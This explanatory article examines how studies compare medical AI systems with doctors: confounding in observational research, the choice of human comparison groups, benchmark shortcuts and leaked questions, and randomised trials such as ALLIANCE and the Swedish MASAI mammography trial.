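Here *a* is the risk factor's prevalence in one group divided by its prevalence in the other, and *b* is the risk for people with the factor divided by the risk for people without it. In the invented example, high-risk patients were three times as common in the open group (60% against 20%) and had four times the risk of other patients (20% against 5%). Confounding this strong can produce a false ratio of at most 12 ÷ 6 = 2, and the ratio in the example was 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75.

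Difficult gallbladders could fully explain a ratio of 3.16 only if they were about 5.8 times as common among robotic patients and carried 5.8 times the risk, even after adjustment for everything in the records. That is possible, but it would be a very strong bias to be missing from the records.

Kalata and colleagues also tried to avoid confounding by using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which operation patients get but should not otherwise affect their results. They used the growth of robotic surgery in each region. Where you live influences whether your surgeon uses a robot but should not affect how inflamed your gallbladder is. The relative risk fell to 1.88 (interval 1.14 to 2.63), which suggests that confounding explained some of the extra risk but not all of it. The method fails if regions that adopted the robot quickly also changed in other ways that affected bile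 duct injuries.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in this injury from 0.2% to 0.4% would need about 11,700 patients in each group, nearly ten times as many as in the whole REAL trial. The observational evidence doesn't settle whether the higher injury rate is due to the robot or to surgeons still learning to use it. Hospitals still have good reason to act on that evidence, because patients are injured in either case and keyhole removal of the gallbladder is already very safe.

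Researchers can make observational studies more reliable by first writing down the trial they would have liked to run. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial When a Randomized Trial Is Not Available* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) describes this approach, called target trial emulation. Researchers specify who could join the trial, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, which outcomes count and how to analyse them. They then apply the same rules to existing records and adjust for the reasons that patients got one treatment instead of the other.

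Emulating a trial prevents some mistakes. Suppose surgeons convert 10 of every 100 robotic operations to open surgery, and complications follow 30% of the converted operations but only 5% of the rest. The true complication rate for patients who started with the robot is 7.5%. If a database files converted operations under "open", the robotic rate falls to 5% and the complications from converted operations count towards the open rate. A trial would count those patients in the robotic group, so an emulation must too.

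Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. They used insurance records to imitate 32 trials of medicines and compared their results with those of the original trials. The correlation was 0.82 overall, out of a maximum of 1, and 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely. Trials of surgery are probably harder to imitate, because insurance records show which drug a patient collected but not how skilful a surgeon was.

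Target trial emulation cannot adjust for information that nobody recorded. It is therefore most convincing when the effect is large, when the records contain the main reasons for choosing a treatment, or when the likely confounding would have pushed the result in the opposite direction, as in the American study of cervical cancer. It is much less convincing for a modest benefit such as COMPARE's odds ratio of 0.84 for death, which could arise if the patients who had robotic surgery were slightly healthier to begin with.

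Confounding by difficulty can also affect hospital records on AI. If doctors consult a diagnostic program mainly when a case puzzles them, the patients it assesses will have worse results than others even if its advice is excellent. If they use it mainly for routine cases, it will look better than it is. Developers can often avoid this problem more easily than surgeons can, because a hospital's computer can randomly select the cases the program assesses.

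## Which professionals the AI is compared with, and under what conditions

Even if a hospital randomly selects which cases an AI program assesses, it still has to choose which professionals to compare the program with. They can be average practitioners or the best ones, generalists or specialists, individuals or teams. They can work with or without reference works, familiar equipment, or their own AI tools. Each of these choices can change whether the AI or the professionals perform better, but headlines about AI outperforming doctors rarely mention more than one.

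### Average doctors, the best doctors and specialists

Suppose doctors score 70 on average in a diagnostic test, with a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.) An AI system scores 78, which puts it 0.8 standard deviations above the average doctor:

**(78 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.8**

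The AI outperforms the average doctor, but if doctors' scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of doctors outperform the AI. If specialists average 82 with the same spread, about two-thirds of them outperform it.

These statements are all true of the same test result, and which one matters depends on who would otherwise do the work. Comparing the AI with the average doctor is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise see whichever doctor was on duty, but not for a patient whose doctor would have called in a specialist.

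### Microsoft's diagnostic system in 2025

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

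Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate program with access to the full case file supplied the findings. Another program graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. This was more realistic than earlier tests, which had mostly presented all the facts at once.

In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. The doctors averaged 19.9%. King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO's rate was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians.

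The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years in practice, but all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because they might have found the published answers there. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of medical practice. They also argued that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

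The objection about the doctors' resources is stronger than the one about their number. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best doctor was right only 41% of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 49.3% with a simple prompt. The 41% may overstate that doctor's accuracy, because the top score in any small group is partly luck. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20% and did 36 cases each, the luckiest would score about 33%. Adding more generalists under the same rules would hardly have closed the gap, but it would not have shown how specialists, or doctors with a textbook, would perform.

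MAI-DxO's score covers all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this difference did not favour MAI-DxO. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the AI had probably not memorised the answers.

The grading program ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that MAI-DxO used, so it might have given higher grades to answers in its own style. Microsoft's doctors checked this by regrading 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with five of the program's grades and thought four of those were too strict. Outside doctors would have been more independent, but a bias large enough to explain a gap of 65 percentage points would have been obvious.

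At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time and ordered $7,184 of tests per case, more than twice the doctors' average of $2,963. At a cheaper setting, its tests cost about $2,400 per case and it was right 79.9% of the time, still more often than the doctors.

Most of the advantage over the doctors came from the underlying model. With a simple prompt, o3 reached 78.6% by itself, though it ordered more expensive tests than MAI-DxO did. A hospital that already has access to such a model should compare MAI-DxO with the model alone as well as with doctors.

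The choice of cases may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Primary care doctors learn to consider common and minor causes first, which is sensible in a clinic but hinders them on cases that a journal picked for their difficulty.

### The 2026 results with reference works

In October 2026, *Science* published a further study of MAI-DxO. This time the study included doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The researchers also added 325 cases from emergency department records. The last two rows of the table show the results reported in ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

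| Test | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no outside sources | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 points | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, reference works allowed | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 points | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 points | 1.7 |

The AI's score hardly changed between the three tests, but its lead over the doctors halved. The claim that it was "four times as accurate as doctors" therefore depended largely on which doctors Microsoft tested, which cases they were given and which rules they worked under.

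The whole rise from 19.9% to 36.1% can be credited to the reference works only if the doctors, the cases and the grading were equivalent in both years. The benchmark was the same, and a program again compared each diagnosis with the documented one. But the doctors in 2025 attempted only 56 of the 304 cases, so a different selection in 2026 could have raised the score even without the reference works. A more capable group of generalists could also have raised it.

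A comparison within the 2026 study would avoid most of these problems. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, reports that the generalists' scores ranged from 22% to 36%. If doctors scored 22% without reference works, which would fit the 2025 result, then access to them raised scores by about 14 percentage points, a large improvement that still left the doctors far behind MAI-DxO.

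Neither comparison included specialists. Nori and colleagues pointed out that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to an oncologist, who then directs the advanced tests. Nori and colleagues asked whether researchers should compare such AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams.

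A team of generalists and specialists would do much better than a lone generalist, but its score is hard to estimate from published cases. The correct answer to each case is the diagnosis that the patient's own doctors eventually documented, so in a sense a team has already scored 100%. Comparing the AI with that score would be unfair, because journals tend to choose teaching cases that somebody solved. A fair test would give new cases to such a team and to the AI, with the same access to tests.

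### Emergency patients and internal medicine doctors

Another study in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues in April 2026, led to headlines about AI beating emergency doctors. It tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, in several experiments. The best known used the real records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, an article by the physician Kristen Panthagani in the newsletter You Can Know Things, explains that the researchers divided each record into three stages: what staff knew at triage (the first quick assessment on arrival), after an emergency doctor had examined the patient, and after admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, the model and two doctors could list up to five possible diagnoses. Another doctor read the full record to establish the right answer.

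The model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That is a difference of about nine of the 76 patients. The model did better than the physicians at the first two stages, and there was no difference at the third.

Both of the doctors specialised in internal medicine, so the experiment included no emergency doctors. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, argues that emergency doctors have far more practice at working from the limited information available at triage. She notes that the doctors fell behind at the two stages that emergency staff normally handle and kept up at the stage that belongs to internal medicine. This pattern fits her explanation, but the record also contained much more information by the third stage, which may have made the diagnosis easy enough for everyone.

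Comparing the AI with only two doctors is also a problem. Testing more patients would have made the estimate of these two doctors' performance more precise, but it would not have shown how emergency doctors, or even internal medicine doctors, perform in general.

Panthagani also objects to the measure. An emergency doctor's first task is to check for conditions that could soon be fatal, so a good list of possible diagnoses for chest pain starts with a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely. That list can be the right one to work from even if it leaves out the final diagnosis. She would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition.

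Her last objection is that the model did not interview or examine anyone, and relied on information the emergency team had gathered. This is a fair criticism of headlines about AI outperforming doctors at "emergency room tasks", but it does not undermine the comparison, because the two doctors also worked only from the records.

The researchers drew more cautious conclusions than the headlines suggested. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, researcher Adam Rodman said the main conclusion was that the model works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department. He doubted it would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. The team stressed that the model used only text, while clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. His colleague Raj Manrai said nobody involved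 thought the findings supported replacing doctors, and the team called for prospective trials. The summary for clinicians in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) likewise recommends using such models as a second opinion until prospective studies confirm their value.

NPR corrected its headline after the criticism. The Public's Radio still has the original, *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, while Michigan Public's version has only "doctors". The correction removed a false statement about who took part, but readers still couldn't tell from the new headline that "doctors" meant two people in the emergency experiment.

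Microsoft's researchers plan to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, on triaging patients in emergency waiting rooms. The natural comparison is with the nurses and emergency doctors who do that work now.

### The interface and the rules for answering

Google's AMIE has also been compared with generalists. In the main study of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE and a group of 21 primary care doctors each managed 100 invented cases, with actors playing the patients over several visits. Specialists rated the management plans without knowing who had written them. AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the doctors' overall, and its choices of treatments and tests were more precise.

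AMIE and the doctors both communicated with the patients by text chat. A language model normally works in text, but a doctor can usually see and hear the patient, and press on a painful abdomen. The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study also had to type their questions, to a program that refused vague requests, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

Testing doctors by text chat is fair if a health service intends to treat patients that way. If the patients would otherwise visit a clinic, the comparison should include doctors working in a clinic. Researchers can at least give doctors time to practise with the chat interface before the test, so that unfamiliarity with it doesn't affect their results.

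The AMIE team also tested AMIE and doctors on their knowledge of medicines, with and without reference works. Both scored higher when they could look drugs up, and AMIE outscored the doctors on the harder questions. Testing both conditions is better than choosing one because it shows how much of the gap comes from memory.

Rules about how many answers to give can matter as much as rules about using reference works. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven language models with 22 gastroenterologists who had a median of 18.5 years' experience in their specialty, a stronger comparison group than Microsoft's. Both groups diagnosed 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms. The models listed an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per case, while the specialists listed 1.4.

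Longer lists of diagnoses have an advantage if researchers count a list as correct whenever it contains the right diagnosis. Suppose the first diagnosis on anyone's list is right 40% of the time, and each further one adds 8 percentage points to the chance that the list contains the right diagnosis. A list of five will contain it 72% of the time. Lists averaging 1.4 diagnoses will contain it 43% of the time, although the people who wrote them are just as good at diagnosis. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the most likely diagnosis, or by limiting both sides to the same number of diagnoses, as Brodeur and colleagues did.

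### Doctors who use AI

If a hospital plans to give its doctors an AI system, the evaluation should test doctors using the system, because their combined score cannot be inferred from the scores that the doctors and the system get separately.

Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 56% of cases, only the AI in 24%, only the doctor in 14%, and neither in 6%. One of them is right and the other wrong in 38% of cases. If the doctor picks the right answer in a share *q* of those cases, then:

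**team accuracy = 56% + 38% × q**

A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would raise the team to 94%, while one who tossed a coin would get 75%, which is worse than the AI alone. The AI is right in 24 of every 38 of these disagreements, or 63%, so the team beats the AI only if the doctor chooses correctly more often than that. The team also has less to gain if the doctor and the AI tend to fail on the same cases.

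In an early trial, doctors working with an AI system scored lower than the system alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could use conventional reference works. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

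The doctors evidently missed most of the benefit the model could have given them. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the prompt when the model was tested alone, while the doctors had to work out how to question it themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old and many doctors have had more practice with such models, so the trial is a poor guide to current performance. Its design is still useful because it tested doctors without the AI, doctors with the AI, and the AI alone on the same cases.

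A respiratory study got the opposite result. *LungDiag* describes a program that diagnoses lung diseases from electronic health records. The researchers compared it with nine respiratory physicians on 110 records, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a diagnosis is wrong and when a disease is missed. The program scored 0.745 and the best physician scored 0.541. Physicians who used the program scored higher than both, at 0.834.

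These doctors specialised in the diseases they were diagnosing, which may have helped them recognise which of the program's suggestions were right. The program was also built for one task, unlike a general chatbot. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the cause, but together they show that nobody can assume a team will do better or worse than the AI alone.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should mainly evaluate human-AI teams. They say that contests between a lone AI and a lone human push developers towards replacing people, and don't reward abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a very complex model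 will be wrong.

Part of this argument depends on economic goals, such as protecting wages, that not everyone will share. The narrower argument, which doesn't depend on those goals, is that testing a system without the people who will work with it leaves out something that affects the result.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that studies with people are slower and more expensive. They propose testing the AI alone as a cheap first check, then improving the design with simulated users, and finally testing with real participants when a system is close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably lack the fatigue, emotions and biases of real ones.

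### When to test the AI alone

Testing the AI alone is appropriate when nobody will check its decisions in time to change them. A driverless car has to brake before a remote operator could react, so its developer needs to know how well it drives without help. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example, though they add that other drivers share the road and that operators monitor the fleet. The obvious comparison is with human drivers, but the average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than a sober, careful person.

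A solo test is also useful for deciding whether human review helps. If the AI does better alone than with a doctor, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Goh and colleagues, a hospital can train its doctors differently or change how the system presents its advice. Removing the doctors on the basis of written cases would be hasty, since doctors may catch rare and dangerous errors that such cases do not include.

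A chatbot that gives medical advice to the public should be tested with patients using it, rather than on its own, because patients have to describe their symptoms and decide what to do about the answer. The comparison should be with what they would otherwise have done, which for some people is seeing a doctor and for others is searching the web or doing nothing. Panthagani notes that many people who ask AI about their health mention the cost of care, and she worries that exaggerated headlines will persuade some of them to stay away from an emergency department.

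Nori and colleagues suggest that their system could be most valuable in remote or poorly equipped places. A generalist working alone is a much fairer comparison there than in a large city hospital. But most such doctors have a textbook or a phone, so the 2026 comparison is more relevant to them than the 2025 one.

### How often benchmark papers document the human side

Readers can judge a human comparison group only if researchers describe it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers that introduced 101 AI benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Fifty-two contained no human baseline, which is a score from people on the same test. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it.

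Only one paper mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful but poorly documented. Even so, a reader cannot tell whether the people a model beat had studied each picture or hurried through hundreds.

The group then measured how much such conditions matter. Participants answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks, choosing between two options. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for their eyes to move around it, or for as long as they liked. They read the question before the picture appeared in half of the trials and after seeing it in the other half.

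| Time with the picture | Question first shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before the picture | 68.7% |
| unlimited | after the picture | 75.8% |
| unlimited | before the picture | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues tested 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen scored higher than people tested in the hardest condition, but only six scored higher than people tested in the easiest. A developer could therefore call seven of these models "superhuman" or not, depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which benchmark papers almost never report.

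An 80-millisecond glimpse is not a fair test of what people can do, so the contrast between 13 and six is extreme. But a more ordinary difference, reading the question first, still improved people's results by 5.2 percentage points when they had unlimited time.

The study could not reproduce some published human scores. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, the published score was about 99%, while the participants scored 60.6% at best. They could not enlarge the images, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. The published score also covered the whole benchmark in its original format, so the comparison is approximate. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first, giving them the same questions and answer options as the model, and reporting all the conditions. For tests that depend on fine detail, they also recommend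 letting people zoom in.

People and models often failed on different questions. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even in the easiest condition, and some models missed hundreds that most people got right. A person and a model with equal accuracy can therefore have different abilities, and these differences could allow the two working together to outperform either one alone.

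These participants were members of the public answering questions that need no professional training. A benchmark for medicine or law has to document more, including the participants' specialty and experience, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they had any reason to try hard. Microsoft's 2025 paper documents these things better than most. Nori and colleagues described the doctors and the rules, so critics could identify the weaknesses of the comparison.

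### Scales based on the human population

Even well-documented baselines are hard to compare with each other, because each uses a different group of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring AI against the whole population of the world instead. They rate test questions on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and set the level of each question by the share of people who could answer it:

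**level = −log_B(share of people who would succeed)**

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each ability so that a given level would mean the same thing for reasoning as for knowledge. They found that current AI ranked higher, relative to people, on knowledge than on other abilities, a difference that a single claim of "human-level" performance would hide.

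Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from the results of people who took school assessments and other public tests, then use a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, allowing for age, education, forgetting, health and language. They checked the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. This check is useful, but it cannot confirm the estimates for people none of the tests covered.

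Before using the scale to support claims about professionals, researchers would also have to test the professionals in question, such as cardiologists. Roughly one person in 600 is a doctor, so a medical question that every doctor and nobody else could answer would be at about level 2.8 on a scale with base 10. An AI that could answer questions only up to that level would know more medicine than 99.8% of humanity but no more than an ordinary doctor.

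## Whether better test scores mean better results in practice

An AI system that knows as much medicine as an ordinary doctor may still leave patients no healthier. Surrogate outcomes in surgery pose the same problem. Studies of robotic surgery often report less bleeding, a shorter hospital stay or more lymph nodes removed, but none of these guarantees longer survival or better function.

A shorter hospital stay is good in itself, but length of stay depends on the hospital's usual practices as well as the patient's recovery. The number of lymph nodes removed can also mislead, though less obviously. Surgeons remove nodes near a tumour so that a pathologist can check whether the cancer has spread. Removing more helps a patient if the extra nodes contain cancer or if the finding leads to better treatment, but it can also make survival figures look better when no patient lives longer.

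Suppose 100 patients have the same operation, and 10 of them have cancer in nodes that a surgeon would find only by removing more.

| Pathologist's finding | Few nodes removed | More nodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| No spread | 60 of 70 alive after five years (86%) | 54 of 60 alive (90%) |
| Spread | 12 of 30 alive (40%) | 18 of 40 alive (45%) |
| All patients | 72 of 100 alive | 72 of 100 alive |

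Survival rises in both groups because the 10 patients who move from one to the other did worse than the other patients without visible spread, but better than those with obvious spread. Statisticians call this stage migration.

A surrogate can also improve while the real result gets worse, because a treatment may act in more than one way:

**effect on result = (change in surrogate × its effect on the result) + effects by other routes**

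Minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer reduced bleeding and shortened hospital stays, but more women in the LACC trial had a recurrence or died after it than after open surgery. Blood loss did not reflect whatever caused the extra recurrences. Doctors trust some surrogate measures, such as blood pressure, because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Most AI test scores lack similar evidence that improving them leads to better results in practice.

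### From a right answer to a healthier patient

A score on a diagnostic test is several steps away from a patient's health. The doctor has to accept the program's answer, the answer has to change the treatment, and the new treatment has to work better than the old one:

**extra patients helped = extra right answers × share accepted × share whose treatment changes × share who benefit**

Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 10 more patients per hundred than doctors do. If doctors accept half of those 10 diagnoses, 60% of the accepted diagnoses change the treatment, and a third of those changes help the patient, then the program helps one patient in a hundred (10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × ⅓). If doctors also give one patient in a hundred a harmful treatment because of the program's mistakes, there is no net benefit.

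Researchers have mostly measured test performance rather than results in practice. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Most of the studies tested models with questions about medical knowledge, and very few tested whether a model could write a prescription or summarise a conversation. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that medical exams are popular partly because they are easy to obtain and run.

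### Reading X-rays without the X-rays

A high score may not even reflect the skill that a test is meant to measure. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from four American health systems. They removed the images, trained the model on about 573,000 of the questions with their answers, and tested it on questions it had not seen. It scored higher than every leading model that had the images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

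The model had evidently learned patterns in the questions and answer options. For example, if the correct option tends to be longer or more specific than the others, a model can learn to pick it without knowing any radiology. The radiologists had no comparable training on the benchmark, so the comparison was not fair, and Asadi and colleagues did not present it as fair. The result does show that a system can outscore radiologists on a test of reading X-rays without being able to see the images.

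The group also tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average. Some of that was luck, since random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right. The models often described the missing images in confident detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most types of question than when they removed the image without telling it. Developers who use that instruction to find flawed questions will therefore miss some.

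Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained. The best model's score fell from 68.8% to 23.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

That result exaggerates the problem. Three models guessing independently among five options would give at least one correct answer on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so this method would discard about half the questions in a sound test. It discarded 77%, which still suggests that many of the questions contained clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the remaining questions as absolute measures and do not claim that models never use images.

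Swapping the image is a more direct check. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit of eight systems that anyone can download, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. Four of the systems did use the image, but after the swap they still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Another answered yes whatever image it received. On questions that required the image, the best system beat a text-only model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases), so the image helped much less than an ordinary score would suggest.

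### Leaked questions and selected cases

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include questions and answers from public benchmarks. Suppose 30% of a test has leaked, and a model gets 95% of the leaked questions right but only 60% of the others. It will score 70.5%, but would score only 60% on new questions. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised models' scores significantly, which suggests that the models had learned something about the tests.

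Developers can guard against leaks by keeping questions private or using cases that are newer than the model. Readers usually can't check whether they did. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and it had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Even a test with no leaks can mislead if its cases differ from those in practice. Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of patients who have a serious disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a test where half the patients are ill, 90% of the patients it flags will be ill. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is ill, the same program will flag 9 ill patients and 99 healthy ones out of every thousand, so only about 8% of those it flags will be ill. A doctor who trusted the program there would order further tests on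 11 healthy people for every ill one. The journal cases on which Microsoft tested its diagnostic system included no healthy patients, so the test could not show how often the system would flag healthy people as ill.

### Diagnostic software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested whether doctors make better decisions when they can consult an AI program. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed complex cases in rheumatology, the specialty that treats diseases of the joints and immune system. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, certified software built on a language model, while the other used conventional search tools. All the doctors gave a diagnosis before and after looking things up.

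| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by about 11 or 12 percentage points both for doctors who used the software and for those who used ordinary searches. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, and the groups did not differ significantly in their reasoning or confidence either. Had the trial tested only the software, its makers could have truthfully reported that doctors' accuracy rose by half.

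Doctors using the software reached the same accuracy in less than half the time, which helps a busy clinic, so Yesil Science's description of the result as faster "confident mistakes" is too harsh. But with only 82 doctors, the trial could not rule out a modest difference in accuracy in either direction. The researchers also warned that some doctors relied too much on the software. Doctors who used it rated its support more highly than the other group rated theirs, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether it had helped them reach the right diagnosis.

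### Discharge summaries in London

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary telling the patient's general practitioner the diagnosis, the treatment and what needs to happen next. When an AI writes the summary, its output is the finished work or close to it, so there are fewer steps between the test and the result in practice.

In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues compared AI-written summaries with ones that doctors had written. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how they first developed the AI system, using 52 hospital stays and keeping only nine of them for testing. The 2026 study covered 1,294 stays at five London hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 645 of the summaries from the patients' electronic records, and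 doctors had written the other 649.

According to Imperial College London, twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged summaries by the AI and by doctors without knowing which were which. They would have signed off 92% of the AI's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the doctors'. The study was designed only to test whether the AI was non-inferior, and the AI easily met that standard. Yesil Science's *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026) reports that, in the section on follow-up plans, 26.8% of the AI's summaries and 51.5% of the doctors' scored 3 or more for possible harm from missing or wrong information.

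These are strong results on a realistic task, and they came from a small, cheap model that is now well out of date. The doctors' original summaries are also the right comparison, because they are what patients received. But the harm scores are reviewers' opinions about what might go wrong. The AI wrote its summaries long after the patients had gone home, so the study could not show whether using them would lead fewer patients to miss a test or take the wrong medicine. The median stay was only three days, and a summary of a month in intensive care would be harder to write. The AI sometimes included incorrect information. The team intends doctors to check every draft, but a hurried doctor may check less carefully than a reviewer in a study.

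The results of a Dutch study were less favourable to AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by AI and one by a doctor for the same hospital stay. Total quality scores did not differ. The AI summaries were shorter but less complete, and both reviewers trusted 85.3% of them, compared with 95.5% of the doctors' summaries. Reviewers answered different questions in the Dutch and London studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable. One plausible explanation for the less favourable result is that the Dutch doctors wrote better summaries than the London doctors. If so, a hospital needs to know how good its own summaries are before it can predict what AI would add.

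Stanford has tried a similar system on a working ward. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a pilot in which 11 hospital doctors used AI summaries for ten weeks and reported less burnout and modest time savings. A pilot this small can reveal practical problems but can't measure rare harm to patients.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has better evidence, because researchers followed women after the scan. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI program assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this method and 52,872 to two radiologists without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

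The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This rate is much closer to what women care about than a score on old scans, because a better reading would have caught some of these cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Its upper limit was just below the trial's margin of 20% more, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

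Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, ecancer reported.

The rise in sensitivity is good news, but some of it may come from finding cancers that grew too slowly ever to harm anyone. The published rates imply about 338 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, against about 262 and 93 without. Most of the change therefore came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Even if all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%.

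That extreme case is unlikely, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers presented these counts only as description. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers doctors would otherwise have found two years later.

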